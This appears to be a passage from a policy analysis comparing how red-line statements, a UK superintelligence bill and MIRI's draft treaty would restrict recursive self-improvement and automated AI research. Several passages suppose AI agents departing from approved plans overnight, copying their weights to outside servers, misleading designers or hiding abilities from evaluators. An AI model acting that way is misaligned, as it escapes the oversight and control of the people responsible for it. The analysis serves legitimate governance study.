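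The organisers credit this example to Chinese and American scientists, but it is looser than the Beijing text. The word "significantly" allows small improvements without specifying how small. The example also omits the sentence about new systems, which brings back the problem of companies that train a successor and leave the old model unchanged, and it drops the requirement for human assistance.

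Dropping "assistance" makes the condition much easier to meet, because people can authorise work in which they take no part. If they must also assist, self-improvement stops when they stop helping. In Anthropic's chip port, the company gave its model the job of moving Claude onto a new chip, but people hardly helped. If the move counts as an improvement, it satisfies the Global Call's condition and probably fails the Beijing one. It would satisfy both conditions if "assistance" included supplying the chips and electricity, but then every AI in a data centre would have human assistance and the word would add nothing.

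The sentence in the Global Call also has two possible readings. "Without explicit human authorization" may describe the improving, in which case the ban covers systems that can improve themselves without human approval. Or it may describe the developing and deploying, in which case a company needs a permit to build a self-improving system but not for each later improvement. The first reading is more natural and closer to the Beijing text, but the second matches how governments usually license dangerous things.

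The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", but their example permits self-improvement that a person has authorised. They also class the example as a limit on AI behaviours, which they explain as "what the AI systems can do". This explanation doesn't distinguish between what a system does and what it is able to do.

### Why the statements are so short

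The organisers say they left out the details because red lines are the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and scientists and diplomats will have to define them together. They add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line and that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views. The launch announcement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), presents the range of signatories as the campaign's achievement, because they come from economics, human rights and diplomacy as well as AI science. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. Some of these people would surely have refused to sign a precise ban on automated research.

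In an online discussion of the call, one critic objected that its examples had no clear trigger. The call puts self-replication in the same example as self-improvement, and the critic argued that models keep getting better at self-replication tests with no natural place to draw a line. The critic also worried that people thought they were signing very different things. A defender replied that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants pick an acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe, and having a figure matters more than whether it is ten times higher or lower. On this view, a treaty should state the principle and leave a technical body to set and update the numbers.

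That is a fair defence of a short treaty, provided someone eventually sets the numerical limits. The experts in London found this hard. The Future Society reports that they noted AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, which makes any limit technically and politically contentious. The scientists in Beijing had wanted methods for applying the red lines to be in place before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them.

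The London session produced a more exact idea, an outright ban on "autonomous real-time updating of model weights", though not all participants endorsed it. An inspector could check whether a model's weights change while it is in use, and no one could approve an exception. But none of cases A to F requires a running model to rewrite its own weights, and the ban would cover a fraud filter that keeps learning from new frauds.

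### Self-improvement as a precursor

Another participant in the online discussion asked why the examples left out superintelligence, which seemed to them the most important thing to forbid. Bans on particular weapons or on self-replication, they suggested, might do little to restrain AI agents that surpassed people as far as people surpass animals. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and was a lead organiser of the call, replied that one also wants a red line on the "precursors" of such a system, "and this is why we have a red line on self-improvement".

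The questioner also asked whether the line would apply only to fully autonomous self-improvement, since AI companies already use AI to write code, help with hardware design and evaluate models. They said that a person who approves the AI's decisions without scrutiny might not slow things down much. Companies would also need to measure how autonomous their research was, and even a good measure might only delay superintelligence. The questioner suggested limiting ability instead, measured by how well agents manage long real-world tasks such as running a small business.

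Segerie is right to want early action, because a ban that applies only once superintelligence exists may come too late. But the example in the Global Call is a poor substitute for a ban on superintelligence. A company could build a superintelligent system without crossing that red line if it authorised every round of self-improvement, or if human researchers made the improvements.

### The statements of 2026

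*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, much as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would, and it addresses self-improvement in a separate clause. Its backers range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice. The coalition behind it includes faith groups, labour unions and conservative media voices (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*).

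Under the self-improvement clause, AI systems "must not be designed so that they can", among other things, "autonomously self-improve". This rule restricts a capability and has no explicit exception for human approval. The word "autonomously" partly allows for one, since improvement that a person directs is hardly autonomous. The clause also covers only systems designed to have the capability, so it does not apply to the model in case E, which nobody designed to be good at AI research.

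In July 2026, a gathering of Nobel laureates and other participants at the Vatican proposed a condition other than human approval. Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says that organisations should not start, and governments should not permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor the systems and, if needed, halt them. This is an activity rule, and its condition is better than approval in one respect, because an inspector can test a stop mechanism. It is also more permissive, since a company with a working stop mechanism may automate the loop completely. The rule does not require a stop mechanism from a company that keeps one person in the loop, because that company has not "fully" automated it.

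Monitoring may be the harder half of the condition to meet. Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who chairs the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the press conference announcing the declaration that AI is "developing faster than humans can comprehend", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. If Holz is right, a company could record everything its agents do without understanding it.

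Governments have been vaguer. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders want AI to stay under "human direction, oversight and control" but do not mention self-improvement. They ask states to explore an institution that could bring governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed". They do not name any thresholds, and the only consequence they give for crossing one is that governments would meet. Neither the United States nor China was on the published list of signatories.

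The leaders also called for mandatory testing before deployment. This could miss automated research, because a company can use a model to develop its successor months before releasing the model to customers. Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect welcomed the leaders' call in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) and asked for safety requirements that also cover "internal deployment", the use of a model inside the company that made it.

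These three groups mainly demand that recursive self-improvement be limited "until it can be done safely". They object that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders verify, but they propose no figure. CeSIA and The Future Society also run the Global Call, so within a year the same organisers had moved from an example that would allow self-improvement with human authorisation to a demand that it be limited until it is safe. The new wording restricts the activity itself, so a company could not make its research lawful by approving it. "Limit" could still mean a ban, a cap on speed or a cap on the share of research that AI does.

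The groups cite Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had already asked companies to limit self-improvement. In an open letter of 14 September, Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). The Future of Life Institute also took up Türk's request in its response to the leaders, in which Brakel urged countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement until researchers have done the work to make it safe. Brakel's proposal, too, restricts an activity without setting an amount or making an exception for approved work. But AI agents may do much of that safety research, as in case F, so a limit that covers those agents would slow the research needed to lift it.

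Andy Burnham, now the British prime minister, made the absence of human control part of the definition of recursive self-improvement. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November about "systems that could build themselves without human control, known as recursive self-improvement", Woollacott reported. If that is what the term means, an improvement loop with a person in charge does not count, however fast it runs. Burnham's remarks drew on research by the UK's AI Security Institute into the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone, which is only indirect evidence about AI research.

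### What Chinese official texts contain

Chinese scientists helped write the Beijing red line, and according to the organisers, senior Chinese officials who met the group the next day "expressed enthusiasm" about it. The Chinese government's own texts are more cautious. In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published a new version of its safety framework. In the preface, as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), TC260 observes a "self-accelerating trend" of AI systems learning, optimising and recursively improving themselves, and says that whether the technology's speed and direction may exceed human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance".

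The sentence describes recursive self-improvement but doesn't prohibit anything. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also has a principle that AI should always remain under human control, backed by laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi Jinping had used almost the same words in a July speech. The framework's list of risks inherent in models includes taking system permissions without authorisation and hiding abilities from evaluators, but not self-improvement. TC260 does discuss training on AI-generated data, which is close to case D, but mainly as a quality problem, because poorly controlled synthetic data can compound errors until a model gets worse.

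The other Chinese official statements that MIRI collects don't forbid recursive self-improvement either. MIRI wants an international agreement and chose the quotations to show that China might join one, so it would very likely have quoted any ban it found. The statements are decent evidence that Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI, but weak evidence that China would accept any particular wording.

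| Text | Forbids being able to self-improve, or doing it? | What makes it lawful | Amount of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Being able to | "Explicit human approval and assistance" | None for itself; "similar or greater abilities" for new systems |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (example) | Developing or deploying a system able to | "Explicit human authorization" | "Significantly", undefined |
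| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Designing a system to be able to | No exception, but covers only "autonomous" improvement | None |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Doing it, if fully automated | Means to monitor and halt | None |
| Leaders' call, President of the Republic of Finland | Neither | Not applicable | Unspecified "capability thresholds" |
| CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect | Doing it | Safety | Common threshold, still to be set |
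| Brakel | Doing it | Completed safety research | None |
| TC260 | Neither | Not applicable | None |

### What one approval can cover

Case A shows why the human-approval condition attracts signatures. An engineer who reviews every change to the training code both approves the work and assists with it, which meets even the Beijing condition. "No AIs improving AIs" is hard to read in a way that permits this engineer's work. The Beijing line might still apply to the coding assistant, though, if the assistant could do the whole job alone and nothing stopped it. Compliance would then depend on how well the company had secured its weights and computers, not on the engineer's review.

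In case C, an engineer approves a plan in the evening and the agents work through the night. Suppose the plan is to test a new mix of training data, but the agents find that the mix does not help and start changing the training algorithm instead. The new work is unauthorised if the engineer approved "testing the data mix", but if the engineer approved "raising the model's score", everything the agents do is authorised. A rule that requires only authorisation therefore permits more when the plan is vaguer, so companies will learn to write vague plans.

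Requiring "assistance" gives some protection against this, because no one helps the system while it works overnight. But a company could argue that the engineer assists by setting up the experiment and reading the results. The Beijing text doesn't specify whether help before and after the work is enough.

Neither text limits how long an approval lasts. Suppose the agents make their model 0.5% better each night, by whatever measure the company uses. After 30 nights the model is about 16% better, and after a year it is about six times as good. Whoever approved the work in January had tested the January model and knew roughly what it could do. By December, the same approval covers research by a system that nobody had seen when it was granted. If approval lapsed after a month, or whenever the model had improved by a set amount, someone would have to review the work again.

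A standing company policy raises the same problem more clearly. A board could resolve that its agents may improve the company's models whenever internal tests show no danger. People would have explicitly adopted that resolution, so it seems to satisfy "explicit human authorization". English judges in the 1760s ruled that similarly broad permissions, general warrants that let officers search without naming a suspect, were unlawful. A court might likewise require an authorisation to name the system and the work, although the wording doesn't state that requirement. The Beijing wording is harder to satisfy with a policy because it also requires human assistance, which a policy can't provide.

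The person who approves the work may not be able to follow it. The scientists in Beijing addressed part of this problem with another red line, under which no AI should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. A system that obtained approval through that kind of deception would already have crossed a line. But an honest system can also be too complicated to follow. An engineer might have an hour to read 400 pages of accurate results and decide whether the next run goes ahead. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* handles this better, because its clause on meaningful human control calls for people to have the "authority and capacity to understand" AI systems as well as override them.

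Competition will push companies towards the weakest approval that the wording allows. Participants in the London session expected governments and AI companies to claim that "superficial human oversight" is enough, on the grounds that their country must win the AI race. Company staff who give the approval also have a stake in the answer. As a partial remedy, the second IDAIS statement suggests that, for models above an early-warning threshold, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case (its evidence and argument that a system is safe) before further training.

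The approval condition is useful when a model acts without any approval, for example by copying its weights to an outside server or starting to train a successor that no one asked for. In such cases, there would be no dispute about the scope of an approval or what the approver understood. These would be serious events, and a rule against them is worth having. But a company that wants its agents to do the research can supply the approval itself, which is why the UK bill would also require a person to direct the work and approve each material stage in advance.

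## Forbidding an activity: automated AI research in the UK superintelligence bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime in the UK to let AI systems do AI research without a person directing them. This offence is an activity rule because it applies regardless of the research results. A company could be guilty even if its agents worked unsupervised for a month and found nothing. Doubling the ability of its best model might not be an offence under this rule if human researchers did the work. The bill would also ban superintelligence and restrict some dangerous skills.

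Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets MPs outside the government argue briefly for their own legislation (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). ControlAI had published the text the day before (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). ControlAI's earlier draft dates from May, and the wording has changed at least slightly since. Out-Law News quotes a definition of superintelligence that refers to a system's "capability", where the May draft has "capabilities". This section uses the clause numbers and wording of the May draft, and ControlAI may have corrected some of its slips before September.

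### Six kinds of research

Clause 6 concerns precursor accelerants, which are scientific or technological objectives that would make superintelligence "significantly more likely or significantly more feasible" if achieved. An objective becomes an accelerant only when the Home Secretary names it in regulations. ControlAI's draft leaves most of the list to the Home Secretary but requires it to include automated AI research and development. The draft defines this as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI R&D "to a substantial extent", and lists six kinds of work that count.

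| Kind of work | What the AI systems would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and designs | Produce, choose or refine hypotheses, model designs, training methods, tests or experiments | Agents pick the next experiment overnight (case C) |
| Building and training | Design, write, train, test or optimise AI systems or their components | An agent speeds up training code (case B) |
| Data | Collect or generate training data or training signals | One model writes and marks another's exercises (case D) |
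| Feedback | Design or change reward and self-correction mechanisms | An agent rewrites the scoring rules a chatbot learns from |
| Whole workflows | Manage or carry out research or engineering from start to finish | Claude's move to AMD's chips |
| Hardware | Design, check, make or test chips and equipment intended mainly for AI | AlphaEvolve's change to Google's AI chips |

The word "itself" does not appear in the list, so the bill applies regardless of which AI improves which. It covers the two models in case D even if they come from different companies. It also covers chip design, which Miotti had left out of *A Narrow Path*'s condition.

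The ban also covers much more than frontier AI. Clause 2 defines an AI system as anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. A hospital team building a model to spot tumours on scans might leave a program running overnight to try thousands of designs and keep the best, as machine-learning teams have done for years. The program does most of the work and picks the design, and nobody approves each candidate. If it also adjusts its search based on earlier results, the wording of clause 6 seems to cover it. Prosecutors would surely leave the hospital alone, but researchers might not want to rely on that when the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

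In December 2025, months before the bill appeared, California Insider quoted Miotti as saying that Parliament could restrict the precursors of superintelligence while "leaving untouched many benign specialised AI applications". The bill does this in a narrow sense, since the hospital could lawfully use its scan reader, but the hospital could not develop the scan reader in the usual way without legal risk. The bill would come closer to what Miotti described if it applied only above a minimum amount of computing power, or only to general-purpose models.

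The phrase "to a substantial extent" might have set such a limit, but the draft doesn't specify what the extent is a share of. The hospital's program does nearly all the research on a tiny project. At a frontier company, agents might do a twentieth of the research and still contribute more to the field than every hospital in the country. If a court measures the share project by project, the phrase covers the hospital's project but not the company's many partly automated ones. If it measures across a whole company, a large employer can lower its agents' share by hiring more people.

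The act would come into force three months after royal assent, but automated research would become an accelerant only when the Home Secretary made the regulations, and clause 6 sets no deadline for them. ControlAI set six-month deadlines elsewhere in the draft, for instance for rules to protect whistleblowers. A government that disliked the offence could leave it with nothing to cover for some time before a court compelled it to make the regulations.

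### Material autonomy

An AI system acts with material autonomy if it meets two conditions. It must determine or "materially influence" the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and it must do so without a natural person having specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage of direction or design".

Almost any useful research assistant meets the first part, because useful assistance will influence a method at some point. Whether the ban applies therefore depends almost entirely on approval, as it did with the red-line statements. ControlAI's version is stricter than theirs because approval has to come before each stage, so it doesn't last indefinitely, and because the word "those" ties approval to the particular choices the AI made. A standing board resolution might satisfy the Global Call's wording, but under ControlAI's it would not count as approval of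 a design that the agents came up with later.

How well this protection works depends on the meaning of "stage", which the draft doesn't define. The words "of direction or design" suggest that a stage begins when someone or something makes a new decision about where the research is going or how an experiment will work, and that a training run can last for weeks without starting a new stage. But research consists of such decisions at every scale, from "work on memory" to "halve the learning rate", and only the word "material" separates those that need a person from those that don't. A company would naturally write its own definition into its procedures. If it called each quarter a stage, prosecutors would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that this definition was wrong.

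The "or" in "objectives, agenda, designs or methods" is also ambiguous. A system could count as autonomous if even one of these lacked a person's approval, or only if all of them did. If an engineer approved the objective but not the methods, the system would be autonomous only on the first reading. I would be surprised if ControlAI meant the second, because a company could then escape the ban by approving only the objective.

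ControlAI almost certainly did not intend that result, but courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

Clause 6 also sets no standard for the person who approves. That person could be a new graduate, a contractor paid per approval, or someone reading a summary the agents wrote. Clause 5, which covers dangerous skills such as hacking, handles the same problem much better. It treats a system as acting independently even when people take part, if their involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", they merely supply resources or carry out the system's directions, or they otherwise lack meaningful control over the material steps. But that rule applies only "for the purposes of this section", so it does not cover clause 6.

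The contrast between the two clauses may even make matters worse. A defence lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to exclude token involvement, because they did so in clause 5, and chose not to in clause 6. A prosecutor would reply that approving something means considering it, and that clicking "yes" 300 times in a morning isn't approval. The prosecutor's position is more sensible, but a drafter could end the argument by applying clause 5's rule to clause 6 as well. That change would affect companies whose engineers now approve agents' plans in good faith without following every step, since they too might lack meaningful control.

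### Intent and recklessness

Automated research can lead to a conviction by more than one route, and the routes require different states of mind.

| Clause | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7(1)(a) | Activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development | Intent | Life imprisonment; for companies, the greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover |
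| 7(1)(b) | Activities that risk developing superintelligence or facilitating its development | Reckless disregard | Same |
| 14 | Activities "falling within the description" of an accelerant | Intent | Same, through clause 18 |

A company with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion would face a fine of up to £2 billion, plus up to £2.7 million for each day the offence continued.

Clause 14 largely duplicates the intentional offence in clause 7, because clause 7 counts automated research as a way of facilitating superintelligence. Clause 14's main advantage for prosecutors is a simpler charge, since they would not have to present the concept of superintelligence to a jury. The draft defines superintelligence by a system's power to overcome the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police.

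Requiring intent protects people who automate research by accident, but it also gives managers a reason not to check whether engineers approve every stage, because a manager who believes they do does not intend unapproved research. The recklessness offence is aimed at such managers. Since 2003, English courts have generally treated people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk they took. Clause 8 also covers someone who "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk, if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently. An expert at a well-funded laboratory therefore has to meet a higher standard than a student with a laptop.

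That standard is closer to negligence than to what lawyers usually mean by recklessness, and life imprisonment is a severe penalty for it. English law does allow a life sentence for gross negligence manslaughter, but that offence requires a death. A researcher could break clause 7 by adding to the risk of a system that nobody ever builds.

Under clause 8, courts must also consider extra steps that a company took to prevent superintelligence, but not steps designed to manage the risks of having it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could therefore help a defendant, while a strong sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the system) might not. This is a little odd for automated research, because restricting what agents can access is one sensible way to supervise them overnight.

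Clause 14 requires prosecutors to prove intent, but this protects a company more than its individual employees. Under clause 22, anyone who takes part in activities that "constitute or contribute to" another person's offence has committed it too. To avoid liability, an individual must show that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A technician who keeps the computers running for a company's research agents would have to prove all three.

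### From reviewed code to overnight research

The bill deals with case A well, and better than "No AIs improving AIs" does. The AI assistant influences the engineer's methods and may write most of the code, but the engineer sets the task and reviews each change before it goes into a training run. A person has approved the design in advance, so the assistant does not act with material autonomy. A frontier company in case A could still commit the recklessness offence if the model it was training might contribute to superintelligence, but that would be because of the model, not because an assistant helped with the code.

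In case B, suppose Anthropic had run Claude's move to AMD's chips from London. The company chose the objective, and Claude chose how to write the kernels, with hardly any human intervention. The bill has two plausible readings here. If the whole port was one stage and approving its goal was enough, the company would have committed no crime. If the design of each important kernel was a stage, or if a person also had to approve the methods, the project would have been automated research, a crime with a possible life sentence.

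The meaning of "stage" matters more in Case C. Suppose the agents run 40 experiments in a night and design each one after seeing the result of the last. If every design is a material stage, someone must approve all 40. At ten minutes each, that takes nearly seven hours, so the company would need a night shift. If approval of the evening's plan covers all the experiments, one approval is enough.

The stricter reading would slow research to the speed at which people can read proposals, which is roughly what those who fear a runaway loop want. But this limit weakens as the company hires more approvers, and it creates pressure to spend one minute on each proposal instead of ten. A clearer rule would end a stage after a fixed time or a fixed amount of computing power, or whenever the agents changed the question they were working on. The last condition would cover the agents that drop a failed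 data mix and start altering the training algorithm.

When agents depart from an approved plan without anyone's knowledge, the company probably lacks the intent that clause 14 requires. Once an engineer discovers the departure in the logs, each further day that the company lets the agents continue counts as a new offence. The draft would also require a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from disclosing accidents. To benefit from it, they would have to show that they had taken prescribed precautions beforehand.

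The bill gives the agents in case F no special treatment for doing safety research. The six kinds of work include evaluation methods and self-correction mechanisms, which are common safety research subjects. If the agents choose their own methods without approval, the company commits an offence even if they never find the trick that cuts training costs. Clause 7 excludes several defences to the intentional offence: that the work was meant to bring benefits, that the company followed a voluntary safety code, and that the work was an adjunct to other research. Clause 14 doesn't contain these exclusions, but it also provides no defence to which they would apply, and good motives are rarely a defence in English criminal law.

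ControlAI has a reasonable case for being this strict, since any laboratory could label its work as safety research to claim an exemption. Supporters of automated safety research can answer that people may need the agents' help to understand systems that are getting harder to control. The bill allows laboratories to use agents for safety work if people approve each stage. This slows safety research, and whether the delay is acceptable depends on how much the same rule slows dangerous research.

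### Objectives, activities and numbering

Clause 14 punishes "activities falling within the description" of an accelerant. But clause 6 defines an accelerant as an objective, and an activity can't be an objective. A court would have to decide how an activity must relate to the objective to be covered, and it could do so in two ways.

The offence might cover work *towards* the objective. In that case, a start-up in Cambridge that built an autonomous research agent would be guilty before the agent had done any research. It is less clear whether a company that bought the agent and set it to work would also be guilty, because the company wants a better model and may have no interest in "enabling" automated research in general. Prosecutors could argue that providing computers and data counts as enabling, but that would stretch the word's meaning.

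Alternatively, the court might decide that the offence covers *doing* the six kinds of work. The customer would then be guilty, but the start-up might not be if it never tested its agent on AI research. This reading could also prohibit some of the government's own tests. To find out whether a model can do AI research, evaluators commonly give it a research task and leave it to work, which is automated research on a small scale. Clause 14 has no exception for testing, and clause 16 applies this part of the bill to the Crown, which includes the government's AI Security Institute. ControlAI presumably wants to stop both the start-up and its customer. The bill could do that by forbidding people to carry out automated research or to build systems for the purpose, with an exemption for authorised tests.

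Other problems are simple numbering mistakes. In clause 6, the definition of material autonomy applies "for the purposes of subsection (3)", but that definition is itself subsection (3), and the phrase it should explain is in subsection (2). This seems to have happened because the Home Secretary's duty to name automated research is labelled as paragraph (c) of subsection (1) instead of as its own subsection. If it were subsection (2), every later number would go up by one and the references would work. One of those references is meant to require a vote in both Houses before a minister can add new accelerants, but it currently points to its own subsection.

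Clause 18 sets the penalty for an offence under "section 14(1)", but clause 14 has no subsections. Read literally, clause 18 therefore sets no penalty for the offence of automated research. Clause 20 similarly attaches a fine to section 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review a risk assessment. It should refer to 13(9), which makes it an offence for developers to ignore required precautions. Courts can correct obvious drafting errors like these, though they are more cautious when someone's liberty depends on the correction. A parliamentary committee would probably fix them quickly.

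The forfeiture rules have a more substantial gap. After a conviction under clause 7, a court must order the forfeiture and usually the destruction of relevant model weights, code and equipment, but only if they were used in or produced by work on "an ASI system". A company convicted of automated research may have been far from building superintelligence, so it could argue that it has nothing to forfeit and can keep the improved model after paying the fine.

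### Research that crosses a border

Under clause 38, a person commits an offence only if the activities take place in the UK, which means that "a substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there. The data centre can therefore be abroad. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and can use Google's computers around the world. If its London team directed agents running in Iowa, the team's decisions might well be a substantial part of the organisational steps. An executive in the US who approved or funded automated research at a British laboratory could also be liable, because the clause covers people who direct, control or materially influence work in the UK from elsewhere.

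Activities that take place wholly abroad are lawful. This works badly with the approval test, since a project would often fall under the law because of human decisions made in London. A company could move the decision-makers to California or stop using them. The more of the research its agents run, the fewer people it needs in Britain and the easier the project is to move. The company could still sell the resulting model to British customers, provided the model was not itself a superintelligence.

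Proving where the work happened may also be hard. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, describes how the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image generator. Getty dropped the part of its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. In a civil case like Getty's, a claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a substantial part of the work took place in the UK, even though the work may move between data centres several times a day.

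### The response in Westminster

Part of the government's objection to acting alone is that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available or were built elsewhere. It rejected a proposal for an emergency "kill switch" on these grounds in September, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The same objection applies to clause 38. In the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel partly concedes the point, accepting that the bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement" but arguing that it would make the government face the threat.

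Breese reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience at Labour's conference that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Narayan gave this as a reason not to legislate, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the copyright owners, but that is not a ban on training.

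The infrastructure argument is also weak. Narayan put British data-centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, but Breese notes that the government estimated 1.6 gigawatts for autumn 2024, with 3.3 to 6.3 expected by 2030. Neither argument has much to do with automated research. An agent can write faster training code without using unlicensed novels, and a team in London can direct it on computers in another country.

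The lawyers journalists consulted have mostly discussed liability and the meaning of superintelligence, not clause 6. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing told Breese that superintelligence "is not a defined legal concept". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, argued that only developers and deployers can bear responsibility for what their agents do. His argument supports putting every duty on people and companies, as the bill does. Out-Law News's report on the launch quotes no AI company, so it doesn't show how the industry would define a "material stage", though the industry's evidence on this would be useful.

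Support in Parliament is broader than the government's answer suggests. Stan reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Burnham in favour of the bill. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament the day before the bill was introduced preferred other tools, including licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for the AI Security Institute. A licence could set conditions for an individual laboratory, including what counts as a stage of its research, which is difficult to do in a criminal offence that applies to everyone.

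The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November, but it probably didn't get one. Six days later the Welsh MP Ben Lake was due to open the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). MLex points out that MPs often use bills without government backing to raise awareness, and by that measure Sobel's bill has done fairly well. On 30 November Burnham warned that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), which is close to what "material autonomy" means in plain English.

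Burnham, the prime minister, announced no domestic ban. He wants the G20, which Britain chairs next year, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". One of its four proposed guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. A company could meet that condition while its AI agents did all the research, as long as someone was able to stop them. Sobel's bill would go further by requiring the Home Secretary to seek a treaty that bans superintelligence and restricts automated research worldwide. MIRI has already drafted a treaty that does not depend on finding out whether a person or an AI did the research.

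## Forbidding the research itself, whoever does it: MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research according to its subject and likely effect, so an experiment would have the same legal status whether a professor or an AI agent ran it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text and a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and Article VIII would also restrict research.

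Article VIII covers research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". Like the UK bill's offence of automated research, this is an activity rule, but a doctoral student working alone without a computer could break it.

### What counts as restricted research

The article lists better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored data centres, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. It exempts research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as the work does not advance "general cognitive capabilities".

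MIRI seems to have narrowed the wording over time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears to be an earlier draft. It comes from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| Subject | Apparent earlier draft | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any gain in frontier models' capability, or in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI | Gains that would "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing power needed |
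| Distributed training | All of it, plus methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence to be built outside monitored sites, or that evade the compute limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Only research that meets the general test |
| Chips | Any advance in manufacture or design | The same |
| Lasting changes to the list | Majority of a 15-member council | Consent of both the US and China |

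In the later text, the words "significantly" and "dramatically" leave small improvements in training methods lawful. The items on chips have no such qualifiers, so even a 1% gain in a chip's efficiency is restricted. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues say that the ban would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", so an agency that relied on the commentary would restrict far more than one that relied on the article.

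The list refers to training methods, so it also misses ways to improve a finished model without training it, such as giving it better software for planning its work and checking its answers. Scher and colleagues recognise that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better, and they expect the coalition's technical body to track such advances. Whether Article VIII restricts these advances depends on the vague general test.

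A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, but states would have to stop banned research and refrain from funding, teaching or publishing it. The article contains no test for telling the two apart, so a scientist cannot work out from the text whether a project would need monitoring or could lead to prosecution. In an online follow-up, a member of MIRI's team conceded that they did not yet have a good, specific definition of restricted research.

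Scientists could at least ask the division before starting. The division could also revise the definition, and the head of the technical body could impose an urgent change immediately. That change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved it, and the council's two founding members, the US and China, would each have a veto. This procedure can respond to a sudden discovery much faster than a legislature. But a lawful project could be banned from one day to the next, and national parliaments would have to accept a list of offences that changed without their vote.

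### Why restrict algorithms as well as computing power

AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one still allows progress through the other. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of this reduction from threefold to sixtyfold. In a December 2025 analysis, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested the sixtyfold figure for "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the computing power needed to match earlier models falls.

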